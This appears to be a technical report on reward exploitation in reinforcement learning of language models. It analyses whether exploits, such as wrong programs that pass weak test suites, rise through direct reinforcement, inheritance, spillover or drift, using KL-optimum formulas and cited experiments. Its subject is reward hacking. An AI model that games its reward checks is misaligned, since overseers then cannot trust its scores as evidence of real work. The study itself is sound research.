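# Reward exploitation in reinforcement learning: is it reinforced by the reward, or more probable because the policy has moved further?

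## What is the difference between reinforcing a behaviour and making it more probable?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does. A language model, for example, writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones come up more often. Developers use it on models that can already write fluent text, for instance to make a chatbot more helpful or better at programming. The score is almost always an imperfect measure of what the developers want. After enough training, models often produce responses that score well but don't do what the developers want. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward exploitation.

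Reinforcing a behaviour means making it more probable by rewarding it. A behaviour can also become more probable without being rewarded, because training changes a model in many ways at once. When exploiting responses become more common during training, the increase alone therefore doesn't show that they were reinforced, although their high scores are probably often the reason.

### The training loop

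A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call the model, seen as this distribution over responses, the policy. The base model is the policy as it stands when the reinforcement learning under study begins; it may already have had training in following instructions. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
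2. The scoring procedure assigns each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward, usually the average reward for the same prompt. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise the probability of responses with positive advantages and lower that of responses with negative ones.

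The next round samples from the changed policy, so a response that has gained probability appears more often in that batch and can receive more reward.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard expression for the direction of the update. For whole responses $y$ to prompts $x$ it reads

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat A\right]$$

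Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. The advantage determines whether the algorithm moves the parameters along that direction or against it, and how far.

PPO, the algorithm Schulman and colleagues proposed, takes several updates on the same batch of samples. Without a restraint, this often led to what they call "destructively large policy updates". To discourage such updates, PPO's objective clips the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the batch was collected. (For a language model, an action is one token, which is a word or piece of a word.) With the clipping range at 0.2, raising the ratio above 1.2 does not improve the objective further when the advantage is positive, nor does lowering it below 0.8 when the advantage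 is negative. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

PPO normally needs a second network to estimate the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed that network and used the other responses to the same prompt instead. Their method, GRPO, gives response $i$ in a group the advantage

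$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If three programs in a group of eight pass their tests and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.375, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each failing one about −0.8. If only one program passes, its advantage is about +2.6. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. A lone success on a hard prompt therefore gets a large advantage, which is the same whether the program is correct or has an error the tests missed.

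Trainers of language models usually add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a fixed reference, normally the base model. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the current probability to the reference probability. A coefficient β weights the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy move further. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.04, a learning rate of one millionth and 64 samples per question.

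### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Its prediction serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check provides the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes language-model judges, as well as answer checkers that extract a final answer and compare it with a reference using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic comparison. For code, the usual check is a test suite. All of these scores are proxy rewards. An exploit is a response or behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. An exploit can outscore an honest answer under a reward model, because the scores are graded, but under a pass-or-fail check it can at most equal an honest answer that passes.

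Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, traces it to Charles Goodhart's work on monetary management, which claimed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is a later rewording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, passing the tests may be good evidence that a program is correct as long as nobody selects programs for passing. The law predicts that this evidence will get worse under selection, but it doesn't specify how, which is the question in dispute here.

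The running example comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), in which Zhang trained small coding models on MBPP, a public set of beginner Python problems. Each problem has about three tests. An extended version of the set, MBPP+, has about 105 per problem, and some programs pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. Zhang counts these programs as false positives, which are wrong responses that the check accepts and rewards. The count is approximate because the extended tests have errors of their own. The programs look like honest attempts, but they can still be called exploits because the term doesn't require an intention to cheat.

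A weak test suite also makes systematic errors. It accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it, so the error never averages out. If the errors were random, with a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong responses accepted and a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones rejected, subtracting the group average would cancel the constant part of the error. *Checking the Checkers* explains that the learning signal would then keep its direction and shrink to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ times its size.

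### Four explanations for one rising number

Suppose that on a prompt the base model writes a correct program 30% of the time, an exploit 10% of the time, and a program that fails the tests 60% of the time. After training, the exploit appears 20% of the time. The exploit rate has doubled, which is consistent with each of the following explanations.

Under **direct reinforcement**, the model sampled the exploit during training, the tests accepted it, it received a positive advantage, and the update raised its probability. Training did provide opportunities for this. In the first of the three models that Zhang trained, 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program had no passing program that was correct by the extended tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to false positives. If direct reinforcement explains the whole rise in the exploit's probability, the rise should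 disappear once exploiting samples stop receiving positive advantages.

**Inheritance** is the special case of direct reinforcement in which the probabilities of all rewarded responses grow by the same factor. Suppose that, on one prompt, correct programs go from 30% to 60% of responses, exploits from 10% to 20%, and failing programs from 60% to 20%. Exploits have doubled but are still a quarter of the passing programs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measure this share with the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded response is an exploit, computed for each prompt and then averaged. Under inheritance, the hack fraction stays at the base model's value. If correct programs had stayed at 30% while exploits doubled, it would have risen from 25% to 40% on this prompt. Proportional growth is reasonable to expect when an exploit and an honest pass earn the same reward,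 because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses to a prompt by the same factor. Actual training may not reach that policy.

**Spillover** is a change in the exploit's probability caused by updates on other responses or other prompts. It happens because the same parameters produce all responses. On the same prompt, making failing programs less likely frees probability, and some of it can go to the exploit even if the model never sampled it. On another prompt, programs that ignore empty lists may earn reward because no empty list can occur there. The update can then make such programs more common on this prompt, where the omission is a bug. Spillover can also make an exploit less likely, for instance when other prompts have tests that catch the same mistake. It should persist when exploiting samples are removed from training and disappear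 when nothing connects the updates. Li and colleagues rule out influence from other prompts by giving each prompt its own copy of the model.

In **reward-independent drift**, the exploit becomes more probable even though the reward carries no information about it. For example, repeated updates might make the policy more likely to write whatever it already tended to write, which may include a careless shortcut. Spillover depends on which other responses earned reward, but this drift would occur regardless. The obvious test is to assign rewards at random, because the exploit should still become more probable if drift is the cause.

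Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make part of this division exact. They idealise training as a smooth climb up the reward gradient and ask when the exploits' share $q$ of all accepted responses grows. Write $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ for the directions in parameter space that make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more probable. The share grows exactly when

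$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The term with $q$ is never negative. It comes from the exploits' own contribution to the reward gradient and, with the directions held fixed, grows as exploits become more common, so it corresponds to direct reinforcement. The other term would remain even if exploits were so rare that their own reward contributed almost nothing to the gradient. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones, which is a form of spillover. When it is negative and large enough, the exploits' share falls even though every exploit earns full reward. No term represents reward-independent drift, because the idealised climb follows the exact reward gradient, without sampling noise or clipping.

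### What "a larger policy update" can mean

If drift makes exploitation more probable, exploitation should increase with the size of the update. Researchers use "size of the update" to mean several different quantities, which do not always increase or decrease together.

A higher learning rate lengthens each step in parameter space. More steps let small moves accumulate, and clipping does little to stop this, because PPO resets the probability ratio to 1 for each new batch. Zhang's 400 steps could each stay within the clipping range and still move the policy far from where it started. Clipping doesn't always act within a batch either. Shao and colleagues took a single update per round of sampling, so the ratio was still 1 when they computed the update, and clipping had no effect.

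A weaker KL penalty discourages the policy less from moving away, but does not determine how far it moves. Zhang set the penalty coefficient β to zero, which removes the penalty. The effect of β also depends on which policy the distance is measured from. In the PPO paper, the penalty applies to the distance from the policy just before the current update, while Shao and colleagues penalise distance from a reference model. In their iterative variant, they reset the reference to the current policy at the start of every iteration, so the total distance from the base model can keep growing under a constant β. One version of PPO doubles β when the measured divergence exceeds one and a half times the target and halves it when the divergence falls below two thirds of the target, so a high β may be the result of a large move.

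The measured KL divergence results from the learning rate, number of steps, β and reward together, so two runs can reach the same value through different combinations. Lambert notes that a run with a heavier penalty may need more steps to get there. Two policies with the same divergence can also behave differently. In the running example, the policy starts at 30% correct, 10% exploit and 60% failing. Moving to 60%, 20% and 20% gives a divergence of about 0.33 (in natural-log units, counting each category as one response). Moving to 68%, 10% and 22% gives almost the same divergence, but the exploit's share stays at 10%. Comparing runs at matched KL divergence therefore holds constant how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, which makes it useful for testing whether distance alone explains exploitation.

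### Why the cause matters for the remedy

How a team should respond to a rising exploit rate depends on the cause. If exploits rise because they earn reward, the team should repair the reward, for example by replacing three tests with a hundred. If the policy inherited the mistake from its base model, the team could also start from a base model that makes it less often. If the cause is drift, better tests may not stop the rise, and the team needs a lower learning rate, fewer steps or a different constraint on the policy. If the exploits spill over from other prompts, the tests that need repair may be the ones for those prompts.

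The wrong remedy has drawbacks. A strong KL penalty restrains all changes to the policy, including legitimate improvements. Li and colleagues point out that it also holds the model to the base model's mix of right and wrong among accepted answers, which helps only when that mix is better than the one training would have reached. Moya and colleagues object more generally to relying on constraints. If the labels "exploit" and "correct" were swapped on the accepted responses, the training record would stay the same, since the check scored both alike. A rule that uses only that record therefore cannot guarantee that it will reduce exploits without also reducing correct responses, however carefully it limits the updates. It needs outside information about which accepted responses are right. This result concerns only guarantees, so a smaller step may still help in a particular run.

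More than one explanation can also be true at once, and one effect can lead to another. An exploit may start out too rare for the model to sample. Rewarding honest programs can make the exploit more probable as a side effect, until the model occasionally samples it and the exploit's own reward can reinforce it. It would then be wrong to attribute the final rate to reinforcement alone or drift alone. An experiment can measure how much of the rise disappears when one factor is removed, but because the factors interact, those amounts need not add up to the total rise.

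## What does optimising a reward do to an exploit that earns no more than an honest answer?

An exploit that earns the same reward as a correct program becomes more common under the optimal KL-penalised policy, but only by the same factor as the correct program, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference policy. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which also gives the effect of unequal rewards and weaker penalties. Actual training only approximates the formula, and the deviations can change the result.

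### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise the following quantity on each prompt:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose that the policy can be any distribution over responses, with no limits from the model's architecture. Because $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward and the penalty combine into one average:

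$$J(\pi)=-\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

The first term of $J$ is now the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

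The result is standard. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a rule for updating beliefs. The base model is the prior, and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response. On this reading a test suite that accepts two programs has provided equally strong evidence for both, and equal evidence doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses. The formula gives the same answer directly:

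$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

When $r_1=r_2$ the last factor is 1, whatever the value of β.

Suppose that, on some prompt, the base model writes a correct program 50% of the time, an exploit 10% of the time and a failing program 40% of the time, and let β be about 0.91, so that $e^{1/\beta}$ is 3. If the correct program and the exploit both earn a reward of 1, their weights are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The failing program earns 0, so its weight stays at 0.4. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.2, gives the probabilities in the middle column below. The last column gives the probabilities if the exploit earns 2 instead.

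| | Base model | Exploit earns 1 | Exploit earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.500 | 0.682 | 0.536 |
| Exploit | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.321 |
| Failing | 0.400 | 0.182 | 0.143 |
| Exploit's share of rewarded responses | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.375 |

With equal rewards, the exploit's probability rises by more than a third, but the exploit still makes up one in six of the rewarded responses. A weaker penalty moves the policy further but doesn't change that share. As β approaches zero, the exploit's probability approaches 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, and can't go higher. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls the limiting policy the filtered model, which is equivalent to sampling from the base model and discarding everything the check rejects.

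The exploit's probability can therefore grow by at most a factor of one divided by the base model's pass rate. On a prompt that the base model passes 60% of the time, that is an increase of at most two thirds. On a prompt where it writes a correct program 1% of the time and an exploit 4% of the time, the exploit can rise twentyfold, from 4% to 80%, and still make up four fifths of the passing programs, so even a rise that large is compatible with pure inheritance.

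Even a small reward advantage changes this, because the odds factor depends on the difference in reward divided by β. With β at 0.04, scoring just 0.1 more than a correct answer multiplies the exploit's odds against that answer by about 12. If the exploit started with one sixth of their combined probability, it would end with 71%. As β goes to zero, any advantage pushes the exploit's share towards 100%. Graded scores from a reward model will seldom tie exactly, and even under a pass-or-fail check, an added reward such as a bonus for brevity can break the tie.

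Equally rewarded responses also keep their relative odds when the reference policy is replaced during training. Suppose the trainers reach the optimum, make that policy the new reference and train again with the same β. The second round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again and rescales, so the final policy is the one that a single round with half the β would have produced. This doubles the optimisation pressure without changing those odds. Li and colleagues note that the same holds for any procedure that updates a policy by multiplying each response's probability by a function of its reward and rescaling.

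### A share that moves although no prompt's share does

The invariance holds for each prompt separately, but not for the share of exploits among all rewarded responses pooled across prompts. This is why the hack fraction is an average of the per-prompt shares.

A base model might pass an easy prompt 90% of the time, with exploits making up a tenth of the passes, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, with exploits making up half. The hack fraction averaged over the two prompts is 30%, but exploits make up only (0.09 + 0.05)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 14%, of the pooled passes. If the policy moves to the filtered model, it passes both prompts every time. The hack fraction on each prompt stays the same, so the average is still 30%. But there are now as many passes on the hard prompt as on the easy one, so the pooled share rises to 30%.

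Someone who tracked only the pooled share would report that training had more than doubled the tendency to exploit. Li and colleagues show that the pooled share rises whenever prompts with low pass rates tend to have high hack fractions. That pattern seems likely in practice, since a model that seldom finds a correct answer has fewer honest passes, so exploits make up a larger share of its passes. In their small multiplication task, pure filtering would have raised the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points.

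### The change in any behaviour is a covariance

An exploit is often not one response but a feature that many responses share, such as code that handles only the tested inputs. Those responses may earn different rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what the optimum does to any such feature. Their interest was sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the theorems apply to any behaviour. (They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient; the formulas below keep β as the coefficient.)

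Let $g(x,y)$ measure the behaviour, for instance 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. The average of $g$ under the optimal policy is the base model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is itself the base model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the original average of $g$ leaves a covariance. This is their Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

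A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when the base model's responses that show it tend to carry the larger weights. For a yes-or-no behaviour with base probability $p$, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with the feature and $m_0$ the average among the rest. In the worked example the exploit's average weight is 3 and that of the other responses is 1.9/0.9, or 2.11. The formula gives 0.09 × 0.89/2.2 = 0.036, which is the rise from 0.100 to 0.136. The exploit gains because the other responses include failing ones. If one restricts the comparison to responses that passed, the reward is constant, its covariance with anything is zero, and the exploit's share stays put.

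The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the change when the base model almost never or almost always shows the behaviour. An exploit with probability zero stays at zero, and a very rare one can become common only if its weight is far above the average.

Under weak optimisation, meaning a large β, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g,r)$$

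A yes-or-no behaviour then becomes more common if responses that show it earn a higher mean reward than responses that don't. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that if the covariance, averaged over prompts, is positive, the behaviour is certain to increase at any pressure below some level. In the worked example, the exploit's mean reward is 1 and the mean of everything else is 0.56, so the approximation predicts a rise of 0.044. The exact rise was 0.036, which is reasonably close given that the penalty was weak enough for the failing programs to lose more than half their probability.

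Neither theorem requires the scorer to detect the behaviour or reward it specifically. If programs with many comments pass more often because careful programs tend to have comments, comments become more common. This counts as direct reinforcement because the commented programs received the reward, even though nobody rewarded commenting itself. If the reward is statistically independent of the behaviour in the base model's responses, the covariance is zero for every β, so the behaviour is as common at the optimum as in the base model, however weak the penalty. The optimum therefore can't produce drift that is independent of the reward. It also can't produce spillover between prompts, because the derivation lets the distribution on each prompt vary freely. If either appears in an experiment, the training procedure or the model must explain it.

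An exploit that earns less than an honest answer can still become more common at first. Suppose the score is the fraction of tests passed, and the base model writes correct programs (reward 1) 10% of the time, exploits (reward 0.5) 10% of the time, and programs that earn nothing the rest of the time. The exploit earns more than the other responses, whose mean reward is 0.11, so optimisation initially makes it more common. Its share peaks at 15% when $1/\beta$ is about 2. By then, correct programs have become common enough to raise the mean reward to 0.5, which equals the exploit's reward, and further optimisation makes the exploit rarer. At $1/\beta=5$ its share is down to 7%. Higher-scoring honest answers do eventually displace the exploit, but a team that stops early would see only the increase.

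Shapira and colleagues' third theorem covers best-of-n, where one draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than $y$. A draw wins if the other $n-1$ all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ draws could be the winner. The change in the behaviour is therefore

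$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\;U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

This has the same form as Theorem 1, except that only the ranking of the rewards matters, not their size. Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters, so any increase in exploits must come from selection by the reward.

The proof assumes that the highest reward among the draws is unique, so the formula fails for a pass-or-fail check, where several draws often tie. If ties are broken at random and at least one draw passes, the winner is a random draw from the base model's passing responses. In the worked example with $n=4$, at least one draw passes 97.4% of the time, and one in six of those winners is an exploit, so 16.2% of all selected responses are exploits. The share of exploits among passing responses is again the same as in the base model, but it would change if the tie-break preferred, say, the shortest program.

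### When more pressure reverses the direction

The mean-gap condition holds only for weak optimisation. As the pressure $1/\beta$ grows, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ depends increasingly on the highest rewards in a group, so a few extreme scores can outweigh a low mean.

Suppose the base model answers honestly 90% of the time and earns 1. The other 10% of responses try to exploit the scorer. Most fail and earn 0 (9.9% of all responses), but one response in a thousand finds a flaw and earns 5. Exploit attempts therefore earn 0.05 on average, far less than honest answers, so weak optimisation makes them rarer at first.

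| Pressure $1/\beta$ | Probability of the exploiting class | Mean reward within the class | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 6.8% | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 4.74 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 77% | 4.98 | 4.8 |

A lemma from Shapira and colleagues explains the turn. As optimisation pressure increases, the frequency of a behaviour changes at a rate equal to the behaviour's covariance with reward under the current policy, not under the base model. Optimisation also raises the share of exploit attempts that succeed. Once about a fifth succeed, attempts earn more on average than honest answers, and the exploit rate starts to climb. Shapira and colleagues also give an opposite example, in which a behaviour with a steady, moderate reward becomes more common under weak optimisation but less common under strong optimisation, because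 a few responses without it score very high.

In this example, exploitation is less common than in the base model at a KL divergence of 0.19 and far more common at 4.8. The reward causes the entire rise. If the scorer gave the flawed responses 0 instead of 5, the exploiting class would fall to 1.5% at the same pressure of 2. An exploit that appears only under larger updates can therefore be a pure case of direct reinforcement, even though a plot of exploitation against KL divergence would suggest that the policy has moved too far, and a stronger penalty would indeed prevent the exploit. More training can produce the same reversal without changing β. Resetting the reference once after reaching the optimum at $1/\beta=1$ and training again leads to the policy at $1/\beta=2$.

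Under best-of-n, the exploiting class also shrinks and then grows, but the reversal comes at a very different point. Keeping the best of three draws cuts the class to 0.4%, because an honest answer beats a failed exploit. The class doesn't pass 10% again until $n$ is about 105, when the draws are likely enough to include a successful exploit. Raising the reward for a successful exploit from 5 to 50 would not change the best-of-n result, but the KL optimum would switch to exploiting at a far lower pressure.

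With a pass-or-fail reward, no such reversal can occur in the optimal policy on a single prompt. Every weight is either 1 or $e^{1/\beta}$, so $m_1-m_0$ is the difference in pass rates between responses with and without the behaviour, multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}-1$. Its sign is the same at every β. If an exploit on one prompt becomes rarer and then more common while the pass-or-fail check stays the same, the cause must be something not included in the optimum.

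### Why gradient training departs from the optimum

Training changes parameters in small steps along a gradient, and this doesn't preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses even if the model has only one prompt to learn. Give each response its own adjustable score, called a logit, and let the policy be the softmax of the logits, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Following the gradient of the expected reward, the logit of response $z$ changes at the rate $\pi_z(r_z-V)$, where $V$ is the current pass rate. The factor $\pi_z$ is there because a response affects the expected reward only as often as it occurs. For two responses that both earn 1, subtracting one rate from the other gives

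$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$$

When an exploit and a correct program earn the same reward, the more probable one gains on the other. If the correct program has probability 0.5, the exploit 0.1, and the pass rate is 0.6, the log-ratio of the correct program to the exploit grows at (0.5 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 per unit of training time. Multiplicative updates omit the factor $\pi_z$, the answer's own probability, so both logits rise equally and the odds stay the same.

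The effect can be large by the end of training. Suppose a prompt has one correct program with probability 0.5, one exploit with probability 0.1 and one failing program with probability 0.4. The exact solution for this case shows that the exploit's share of passing programs falls from 16.7% to 2.9% by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. The KL optimum with the same pass rate would have kept it at 16.7%. If the exploit instead starts at 0.5 and the correct program at 0.1, the exploit's share rises from 83% to 97%. Both programs earn the same reward in each case, so training favours whichever one was more probable under the base model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the speed along this path but, with large enough groups, not the path itself.

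The calculation applies to individual responses, so how fast a class of responses gains depends on how probable its typical member is. Suppose correct programs make up half of all responses, split among fifty different programs at 1% each, while the exploit is always the same program, at 10%. The exploit is then more probable than any single correct program, and its log-ratio to each of them grows at 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036. It therefore gains on the correct class as a whole, even though that class is five times as common. Whether exploits are more repetitive than honest solutions is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a hard-coded output and a subtle bug. Real language models complicate this further because similar programs share tokens and parameters, so their probabilities tend to rise together.

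Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the equivalent result for GRPO and add the effect of drawing a limited number of samples. In a group of eight, a response with probability 0.5 appears four times on average and one with probability 0.1 appears 0.8 times, so the first gets five times as many upward pushes. The rarer response is missing from 43% of groups, and in those groups its probability falls because the other logits rise. Lochab and colleagues checked this in a toy setting with three accepted responses, where they could observe every probability, and found that training concentrated on whichever accepted response the policy had preferred at the start. When they started the accepted responses at equal probabilities, chance differences in sampling made one more probable, and training then amplified the difference. A single run in which exploits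 become more probable relative to correct answers is therefore weak evidence that the reward favours exploits, and several runs with different random seeds would be needed to tell.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that, at the KL optimum, a correct response's gain is proportional to its base probability. This is the same result as the invariance, although they describe it as a bias that sharpens the distribution. In the worked example, the correct program gains 18 percentage points and the exploit 3.6, but each has grown by 36%, so the odds haven't moved. Their other proposition does describe a departure from inheritance. If training uses only the rewards of the responses it has sampled and treats the rest as failures, a rare response's reward is less likely to be counted. This also affects the reversal described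 above. An exploit with probability 0.001 turns up in only 6% of groups of 64 samples, so a run could go on for some time before the payoff of 5 had any influence, and the exploit might then appear suddenly.

Without a penalty, a pass-or-fail objective gives the same score to every policy that always passes, including one that writes nothing but exploits. With a small penalty coefficient β, the optimum is unique again, but Dymetman argues that a real model may be unable to represent it exactly. Among the policies the model can represent, a small β gives more weight to a slightly higher pass rate than to a much closer match to the base model. In his numerical example with three accepted responses, one policy passes 93% of the time and keeps their base proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but gives almost all its probability to one of them, raising that response's share of accepted output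 from 36% to 90%. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher. If the favoured response were an exploit, the hack fraction on that prompt would rise sharply, even though the exploit never earned more than the alternatives.

The single-prompt gradient result assumes infinitesimal steps along the exact gradient, but most language-model training uses the optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This rescaling can cancel some of the advantage that frequent responses have. Li and colleagues point out that under Adam, an exploit that starts out less probable than the correct answer can overtake it, which is impossible under the equation above. Adam's step rule alone can therefore be enough for an exploit to overtake the correct answer, without a higher reward or any effect from other prompts.

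## Does exploitation follow from how far the policy has moved?

Within a single training run, exploitation often becomes more common as the policy moves away from the base model, but the reward rises at the same time, so distance may not be the cause. Exploit rates can differ widely between runs that start from the same policy and move about equally far from it under different rewards, so distance alone doesn't determine them. The clearest such comparison involves robots, and the evidence from language models is less direct.

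### Proxy reward, true reward and distance

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence when a language model trains on human preferences. The optimal KL-penalised policy behaves this way as long as the pressure $1/\beta$ is low. Its mean reward rises by about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward among the base model's responses, and its divergence is about $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating β gives

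$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\approx\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Checking whether responses really improve, rather than just score higher on the proxy reward, takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a second reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the ground truth.

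The gold model had 6 billion parameters. It compared pairs of responses, and the researchers used about 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold model's score. They used a KL penalty with PPO in only one experiment.

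The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients take different values for the two methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient.) A larger $b$ means an earlier decline. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Both formulas are empirical, and the second can't hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

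Reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimisation. The divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats (natural-log units). In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gold score therefore rose and later fell at larger divergences than it did with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms.

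The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

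### Why a curve against KL divergence can't identify the cause

It's tempting to read a falling gold score at high KL divergence as evidence that moving too far causes exploitation. But the policy moves because training is raising its reward, so anything that increases with one will tend to increase with the other. The approximation above makes the problem exact. If an exploit has probability $p$ in the base model, its probability at the optimum changes by about

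$$\rho\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the exploit and the reward among the base model's responses. A policy that changes only because of the reward will thus show exploitation climbing smoothly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Take the earlier example in which a correct program and an exploit both earn 1 and the exploit starts at 10%. At a divergence of 0.11 the approximation predicts a rise of 3.8 percentage points, and the exact rise was 3.6. A plot of those numbers would look just like exploitation caused by distance, as would the late takeover by the rare exploit that earned 5.

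KL divergence does limit how much an exploit's rate can change. At a divergence of 0.11, an exploit that starts at 10% can end anywhere between 0% and about 26%, depending on the direction of the move. (Removing it completely and scaling up everything else costs only $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105.)

The gold-model experiments allow a comparison at fixed distance, because Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy, the amount of data and the algorithm the same. For reinforcement learning, they could hold $a$ constant across all proxy sizes, and only $b$ changed. At the same KL divergence, policies trained against larger proxies generally had higher gold scores. If distance alone caused the decline, all the proxies would have produced the same curve. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores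 at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

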